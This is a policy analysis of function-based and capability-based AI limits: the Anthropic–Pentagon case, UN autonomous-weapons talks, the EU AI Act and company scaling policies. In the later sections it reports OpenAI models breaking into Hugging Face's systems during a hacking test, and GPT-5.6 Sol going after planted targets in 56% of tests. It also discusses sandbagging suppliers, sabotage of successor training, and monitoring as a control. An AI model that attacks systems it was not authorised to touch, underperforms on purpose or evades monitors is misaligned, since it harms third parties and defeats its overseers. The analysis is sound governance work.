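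The majority's point about training is correct, but it applies to every company that trains models for the military. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because it had openly named the functions it would withhold. A supplier that quietly trained its model to perform badly at the same tasks would be more dangerous to the department and much harder to detect. The ruling may therefore discourage limits that customers can read in advance.

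Both sides also cited the unreliability of AI, which was Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous warfare. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the judges at the appeal hearing in May suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, could justify removing Claude altogether.

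On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the petition, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

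### What states agreed in Geneva

A treaty would bind governments, so a government couldn't avoid the limit by changing suppliers. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Before the November 2026 meeting, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents.

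Countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed on 21 November to continue the talks for two more years, after a week of meetings and a final night of argument over a few words. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement. The UN's disarmament chief agreed, though she acknowledged that it could be seen positively or negatively. Campaigners replied that the technology now has time to overtake the diplomacy.

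Some observers and former military officials suggest negotiating in a forum where no single country could block a text. Supporters could then have a binding treaty sooner, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the opponents include major arms producers. Delay matters because armies don't yet depend on these weapons. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, but not on a large scale.

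### Recognition, addition and improvement

The first test of a stable limit is whether an enforcer can recognise a breach. A military can usually tell from the design and logs of its own weapon whether it waited for an operator. This is harder for another country, because a drone that waits for approval can look the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second. A supplier may know even less. Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its terms from the prompts, and would have had to rely on the department, its contractors or the press.

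The rules on weapons do worse on the second test, which is whether permitted tasks add up to the forbidden one. Directive 3000.09 lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, identify and track possible targets, decide when to fire and guide the munition. The operator only has to select the targets, and the ranked list shows how little that can involve. A treaty that forbade machines to select and engage targets would have the same gap unless it also set conditions for the person's review. The ICRC's broader meaning of "select" might help if states applied it to software that prepares targets as well as to the weapon that strikes them.

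Better models would affect each limit differently. Anthropic excluded autonomous warfare because Claude wasn't reliable enough, so a sufficiently reliable model would remove that reason. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would grow stronger, since a better model could find out more about more people. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to machines that kill people, however accurate they are. But greater accuracy will probably make any rule against such machines harder to keep. Officers will have less reason to question the target list, and an army that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't, particularly when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator.

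Control over nuclear weapons is under less of this pressure. The decision to use them is extremely rare, and a government can require several people to act before a launch is physically possible. Better judgement in a model would not remove those steps, but it could make a president more willing to believe a false warning.

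## Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive function-based law for civilian AI so far, though it doesn't cover military systems. It bans only a few uses outright. For a longer list, such as ranking job applicants, it lets companies sell AI systems that meet requirements on testing, data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act mostly avoids having to identify a system's function from the work it does, because it relies on the purpose stated by the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. That is simple for a program sold only to rank applicants, but the provider of a chat assistant can truthfully say it is for almost anything.

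### A law for products with one purpose

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 and took the idea of intended purpose from product-safety law. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. The manufacturer must meet one technical standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. The proposal took a similar approach to software, classing a system as high-risk if its provider intended it for a listed use in areas such as education, employment, policing and border control.

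Boine and Rolnick trace this approach to the public debate of the late 2010s, which largely concerned statistical software. The best-known case was COMPAS, a program that American judges and probation officers used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. It calculated its scores from five or six facts, such as age and number of earlier arrests. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. The danger of software this simple depends mainly on where people use it. Boine and Rolnick classify 18 of the 21 uses on the 2021 list as helping to decide whether someone can access a critical service or exercise a right.

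By then OpenAI had released GPT-3, in June 2020, and it had no intended purpose. This made it hard to classify and would have made the requirements hard to apply. Under the proposal, a provider's tests had to suit the intended purpose and didn't need to go beyond it. The purpose also determined how long the provider had to keep the system's logs and how accurate the system had to be, so nobody could decide how accurate GPT-3 should be without first deciding what it was for.

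Legislators added provisions on general-purpose AI late in the process, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. During the final negotiations, Boine and Rolnick compared this to fitting a square peg into a round hole, because the rest of the text still depended on end uses. The final Act, published in July 2024, has two sets of rules, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises as governing AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A model here is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chat assistant. One company often provides both and can have duties under both sets of rules.

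### How the system track works

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this use in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose that the provider could have expected.

The high-risk list, Annex III, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It includes only the uses named within each area, and the Commission must follow a formal procedure to add one. Under a separate rule, AI is also high-risk in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices.

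A provider can exempt a system on the list if it does only one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make

The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work. The provider decides whether a system qualifies, and must then register it in an EU database. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, 2026 changes simplified the information providers have to submit but kept registration mandatory.

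The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, but software that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding probably can't. Reducing a system's autonomy by requiring a person to approve each result doesn't take it off the high-risk list either, since human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

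Under the guidelines, the European Commission would also classify a combination of modules as high-risk if together they influence a decision on the list, even if each module would be exempt alone. It would treat AI agents the same way if their linked actions serve such a purpose. This approach handles combined tasks better than the weapons rules do, though an inspector still has to discover that the modules are connected.

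Responsibility can also move from one company to another. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider, even if they don't alter the software. This applies to general-purpose systems too.

### How the model track works

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The documentation must describe the model's intended tasks, but the duties apply whatever those tasks are.

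Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if technical tests and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent. The Act presumes high impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 operations, though experts dispute how well training compute measures capability.

The underlying test is whether a model matches or exceeds "the most advanced models". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes this standard as deliberately broad, because the Commission expects it to evolve. A provider may argue that its model falls short despite the compute used, but the provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission has wide discretion. Because the test is relative, a model could in principle stop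 qualifying when better ones appear, even though it could still do as much harm as before.

### One assistant, two hiring tasks

Suppose an AI company sells a chat assistant built on a model with systemic risk, and all the company's materials for the assistant exclude high-risk uses. A retailer buys access for its staff and starts using the assistant in hiring. Once the high-risk rules apply, the duties would be roughly as follows.

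| What happens | What the AI company owes | What the retailer owes |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases the model and the assistant | The duties for general-purpose models and for systemic risk | Nothing |
| A recruiter lists the tasks and qualifications, and the assistant writes the advertisement | Model duties only | No high-risk duties |
| The assistant also decides which qualifications the job needs | Model duties only | Possibly a high-risk provider's duties |
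| The retailer builds a tool on the assistant that ranks applicants | Model duties, and possibly some help for the retailer | The duties of a high-risk provider and of a user |

The second and third rows follow an example in the draft guidelines. The Commission would exempt a system that only turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description, because this has little influence on who gets the job. It would not exempt a system that generates the qualifications itself from a general description of the post, because the qualifications affect who can get the job.

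With a chat assistant, the wording of a prompt may determine whether the user or the assistant sets the requirements for a job. A retailer's recruiter who asks for "an advertisement for a store manager with three years' experience" has set the requirement. If the recruiter asks only for "an advertisement for a store manager", the assistant may add five years' experience and a degree. A developer could build a dedicated advertising tool that does not run without a list of qualifications, but a general assistant accepts both requests. It is unclear whether the shorter prompt would change the assistant's intended purpose and make the retailer a provider.

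Ranking applicants is a clearer case. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that sends job descriptions and CVs to a general chat system with a standard prompt and receives a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't changed the model. The retailer would be in the same position. It would have to manage the tool's risks, check its data, document and log its operation, provide for human oversight, and, before using the tool, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. As the tool's user, it would also have to assign competent people to supervise it and tell applicants that it is being used. These duties would apply even if a recruiter had the right to overrule the ranking.

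The retailer would need information that only the AI company has, such as how the model was trained and tested. Article 25 normally requires the AI company, as the original provider, to share necessary information and give reasonable technical access. But this duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer could then have to show that its tool is accurate without the AI company's help.

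Schnurr considers it unclear whether a company that forbids high-risk uses could still have to provide help under another part of Article 25. That part requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and help they will give, and it has no exception for companies that forbid high-risk uses. His paper was published through CERRE, a think tank whose members include Microsoft. He wrote it before the final text of the 2026 amendments was available, but Steptoe confirms that the amendments kept the existing exception for providers who forbid high-risk uses.

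Much everyday use falls between drafting and ranking. Schnurr describes HR staff who still rank candidates themselves but ask an assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. The draft guidelines would exempt a system that organises the information in CVs, but not one that judges how well a candidate fits the job. A skills comparison could do either, depending on what the recruiter asks for. If regulators set the threshold low, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems, which Schnurr thinks would be disproportionate.

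An employer might become a provider without knowing it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a scenario in which one employee uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs after Microsoft has forbidden this. The employer might then have to meet all the provider's duties or risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb". The practice comes to light when a rejected applicant uses data-protection law to ask how the company made its decision. It is easier to establish the tool's function at that stage, but the applicant has already been turned down.

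### Whether a usage policy relieves the provider

AI companies can try to avoid high-risk duties by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms. Lawyers and regulators differ on whether this is enough.

The argument for the provider starts from the definition of intended purpose. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance told the news service MLex, in an article published by CEE Legal Matters, that a provider could distinguish between designing a system for a high-risk use and not preventing that use, provided its documents don't refer to such uses. An express ban strengthens this argument because it puts the forbidden use outside the provider's stated purpose, and Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who puts the system to that use anyway. CEE Legal Matters reports that some providers have already added such bans to their licences.

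The Commission's stricter draft guidelines would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. This applies particularly where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the banned use.

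Both views would probably protect a provider that excludes hiring everywhere, from its contracts to its sales demonstrations, but not one whose salespeople show recruiters how to rank CVs. The views differ on a provider that markets an assistant for general office work without mentioning hiring. Under Savova's argument, this provider would only be allowing its assistant to be used in hiring, while the Commission would treat it as intending that use. The Commission's view seems more convincing where a provider advertises its assistant for any office task, because ranking applicants is an office task. It is less convincing as a general rule, because the Act distinguishes intended uses from foreseeable misuse.

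The Commission's test also makes function-based classification depend partly on capability. As models improve, more high-risk uses become feasible and foreseeable, so a provider would have to exclude more of them to keep the same classification. Consistently excluding those uses would still preserve the classification, however capable the model was.

A provider's duties are less clear when customers ignore the ban. Schnurr asks whether the provider needs technical safeguards as well as a written restriction, and notes that a company selling access to many customers may be unable to monitor what they build. A filter that blocked every CV would also block applicants who want help with their own CVs, a use the draft guidelines place outside the high-risk list.

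A provider that forbids a use may lose some customers. CEE Legal Matters suggests that businesses could start choosing assistants partly by which uses the provider allows. It also considers a hypothetical case in which OpenAI lets only a few valuable clients use ChatGPT to screen CVs, and suggests treating their version as a separate system so that other customers wouldn't have to follow the high-risk rules. The limit would then depend on the user as well as the function.

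### The law in December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models are in force, but the main rules for high-risk systems are not. Providers of new general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines, from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

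The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026, days before most of those duties would have applied. Providers and users of systems on the Annex III list now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. A retailer that ranks applicants with a chat assistant therefore has no high-risk duties under the Act yet, although data-protection and discrimination law still apply.

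The delay was partly because companies didn't yet know how to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would explain the requirements. European Parliament Research reports that they had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on classification, and published a draft on 19 May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* says that this helped the postponement pass, and that more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

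The classification guidelines are still a draft. Even the final version won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "intended purpose" means. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain when a change of purpose makes someone a provider.

The outright bans, which have applied since February 2025, are also mostly based on function. They cover practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists a ninth ban, added by the Omnibus, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026.

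### What each track catches and misses

The system track can cover harmful uses of weak technology. The Act would regulate a simple statistical formula that ranks applicants unfairly much like a ranking tool built on an advanced model. It also places duties on the company that knows the setting. The retailer can check whether its tool disadvantages older applicants, while the model's developer may never see the results.

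But the list leaves out some of the most dangerous uses, such as searching another company's server for flaws to attack or improving the code that trains the next AI model. The track also works poorly if nobody chose the high-risk purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a shop fully staffed might start filtering job applicants on its own. Schnurr considers Article 25 badly suited to such cases because the purpose comes from the agent's behaviour rather than from a decision to use it for hiring.

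The model track can cover these cases because its duties don't depend on anyone choosing a high-risk purpose. If the coding agent runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer has to assess dangers such as help with cyberattacks, even if every customer uses the agent only to fix billing software. On Schnurr's reading, the exemption for purely internal use doesn't extend to such models, so a company couldn't avoid the duties just by keeping a model for its own research. But these duties don't establish whether a particular hiring tool is fair, and a less advanced model can fall outside the systemic-risk duties and still do serious harm in one field.

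Some dangerous systems fall outside both the Act's rules for general-purpose models and its rules for high-risk systems. The drug-discovery program that generated a list of toxins was not a general-purpose model, and designing molecules is not on the high-risk list.

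## Capability thresholds in company scaling policies

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk depend on how capable a model is overall rather than what it is for, but they do not specify which abilities are dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a voluntary policy that names particular dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do when a model has them. These policies are often called scaling policies because they cover what happens as a company trains larger and more capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that deals with the company's duties under laws such as the EU AI Act.

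### The if-then form

Under a scaling policy, a company commits that if a model reaches a stated ability, it will have stated safeguards in place before taking a further step, such as releasing the model or continuing to train it. Suppose the developer of the coding agent promises that once tests show a model can break into well-defended systems unaided, the company will filter requests from the public and train the model only on isolated computers. Both duties would then apply even if every customer used the model to fix billing programs.

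This form lets a company put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them, without having to predict when that will be. But the company has to notice when a model gains the ability. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company at first relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a duty to argue that a model was still far enough below the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. This shifted the burden of proof, since a company that can't make the argument has to act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

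Anthropic's safeguard commitments have become less binding. Earlier versions of its policy committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. A rewrite in February 2026 separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or when every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, as current.

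OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also do this during development, whether or not it plans a release. This wording is firmer than Anthropic's, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI's leaders make that judgement, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

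### The thresholds compared

The thresholds below are abridged. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. New weapons: can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop them | High: helps people with basic training create known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
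| Cybersecurity | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles because of automation | High: as useful as a strong mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Automation: does the work of any Google team improving AI at similar cost. Acceleration: people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially |

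OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the decision to Astra, a new model that was approaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI still used the existing definition when it assessed Astra in September, and it had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

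Several thresholds compare a model with what was available in a fixed year. For new weapons, Anthropic considers whether a well-resourced team could do without a world-leading specialist it would have needed with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI compares a model's help with known biological threats to the help available from the tools of 2021. With a fixed baseline, a dangerous model stays above the threshold after better ones appear, which the EU's comparison with "the most advanced models" doesn't guarantee. Google DeepMind's biology and cyber thresholds refer instead to expected harm, which makes them more like the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues describe, and harder to apply.

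### Triggered by ability, enforced by function

Company scaling policies combine capability thresholds with function-based limits. The trigger is an ability, such as being able to give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help with a known weapon, but the policies define the category of ability by function. Anthropic, for example, tests for help with weapons rather than for skill in biology as a whole.

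Most of the safeguards act on functions or users. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests that look like weapons work, exempts vetted users, and has staff look for signs of misuse. The main exception is protecting the model's weights from theft, which guards against every use a thief could make of them.

When a model crosses a threshold, the company has a function-based limit to enforce and a standard for how well that limit has to work. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that the limit hold against individuals and relatively small teams. For new weapons, it should also hold against well-resourced groups, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic thinks this would probably require the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

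Under a capability threshold, a classifier still has to distinguish vaccine work from weapons work, as it would under a ban. But a ban would also apply to weak models, where the filter would obstruct biologists and prevent little harm. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, a capability threshold delays the restriction until the average harm of a misuse is large enough to justify the value lost from legitimate use.

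### Reliance and access as a trigger

Anthropic's table lists "Capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings depends partly on usage. It covers systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The threshold applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

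Reliance and access depend on the organisation that uses the system, not on the model. The same coding agent might stay below the threshold at a company that makes billing software and cross it at an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successor or with the evidence that people use to judge whether the successor is safe. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments.

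A company can go back below a usage threshold by, for example, withdrawing a model's access to the training code, but it can't easily remove the model's ability to deceive. A company may also cross a usage threshold without anyone deciding to. A new model's release is a natural time to test it, whereas reliance can grow gradually as engineers approve more of the model's work with less review. Anthropic partly allows for this by publishing a general report on its models' risks every three to six months, separately from its documents on new models.

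As a safeguard, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage. At first the argument can rest on what the models are unable to do. As they improve, it has to draw on restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence of how the models tend to behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the argument in eight claims. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, it thinks its other measures would be only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm.

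### Why AI research is hard to fence off

Automated AI research could make every other danger in these policies arrive sooner. It is also the hardest function to separate from ordinary work, because much of it is writing, testing and speeding up code. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

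Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and a typical engineer there merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Even so, a rule barring Claude from AI research would also bar it from much of the company's programming.

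Withholding access to the agent doesn't help much, because an AI company's engineers need it to work on the training code. Vetting users, as the company does for biologists and security testers, doesn't solve the problem because the company itself is the user. The company also wants to automate AI research. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* includes "building an automated AI researcher" in the first of the company's three main goals. A ban on automated AI research would forbid that goal, while a capability threshold lets OpenAI pursue it under conditions.

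AI research is also hard to restrict by task function, because thousands of permitted, unremarkable repairs and experiments can add up to a forbidden research programme. The companies' thresholds address this because they apply to the total effect rather than to individual tasks.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure it

Anthropic considers its threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could fully replace its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
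- It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial reason.

The earlier rate means both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

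This is a demanding test. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to produce the 81-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this kind of calculation to researchers' labour. Algorithmic progress also depends on computing power for experiments, and she assumes that the two inputs are about equally important:

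speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If AI adds labour but no computing power, tripling the speed of research takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed and gets a range of four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the effect of its internal models at about 12.

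The answer depends on how much experiments matter. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and computing power 0.3, tripling the speed of progress would take only about 4.8 times as much labour. Under either assumption, AI would have to multiply researchers' labour several times before the speed of progress doubled.

OpenAI sets its Critical level for AI research at either a research agent better than any human scientist or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Doubling the pace of progress would reach Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical level, though it might reach High. Google DeepMind has separate levels for automation and acceleration. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

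Google's acceleration level and Anthropic's doubling test measure what a company achieves with its models, staff and computers together, rather than strictly what a model can do. This makes them closer to usage thresholds than capability thresholds.

### Whether the trigger fires too late

Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. Its 2025 policy included a level for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The current policy has no entry-level threshold. In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement,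 in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

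*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also investigated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research by October, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. A threshold of two is well inside that range, so the estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks it has. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

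On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one judgement is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going.

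Critics worry that such triggers activate late, and Anthropic's filings support this concern. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened. Test scores improve only after the research behind them is done, so a company that waits for them may be deciding how to supervise work its models have already finished.

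Anthropic answers that its policy lets it act on expectations, as it did in November. This deals with the timing but makes the decision harder to check. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date for the expected acceleration.

Early thresholds can also require stronger safeguards than are needed. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought those abilities required the stronger safeguards at the level it had first considered. An early threshold with light requirements would avoid much of this problem, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that adding some such thresholds for AI research "may be sensible".

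Another option is to attach the duty to the activity, whatever the model's capability level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. The requirement would apply without anyone first having to notice that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI was still developing the framework at the end of September.

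Meeting Anthropic's threshold also has limited consequences. The company plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and outside review of its risk reports. It would have to slow down only if one of the two situations involving competitors arose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a separate policy on the speed of development.

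### How OpenAI handled Astra

The clearest case of a threshold affecting a company's decisions comes from cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also introduced monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent, including in training. Constantin puts the monitoring's overhead at about 20% in computing power.

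OpenAI had another reason for caution besides the threshold. During a recent hacking test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in response. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra longer than that, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. Working with experts, it also built an attack that could run commands on a computer through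 a well-defended browser when someone opened a file. It found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a well-defended operating system.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful security requests, and the model refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers outside the model provide a further check. Separate monitors watch its reasoning and actions and can stop a task that appears to go beyond what the user authorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the most advanced security features went only to a small group of testers at first, and that vetted defenders were to get them next.

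### What the threshold changed

OpenAI had not released Astra in early August, but the capability threshold already applied to it. The threshold led OpenAI to restrict its own researchers and to warn the public about the model within a day. If OpenAI had only had a rule against using its models to attack other people's systems, it would have had no duty to act, because no customer could have broken the rule before the model's release.

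It also covered harm that no user intends. OpenAI had to guard against Astra taking unauthorised actions by itself as well as against malicious customers. In one experiment, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A usage policy for customers doesn't address this problem, because no customer asks the model to attack those targets.

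At release, however, OpenAI again limited the model by function and by user. The public version refuses attack work, and approved defenders can do more. The threshold affected when these limits were required and how strong they had to be, but it didn't make attack and defence easier to tell apart. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to security.

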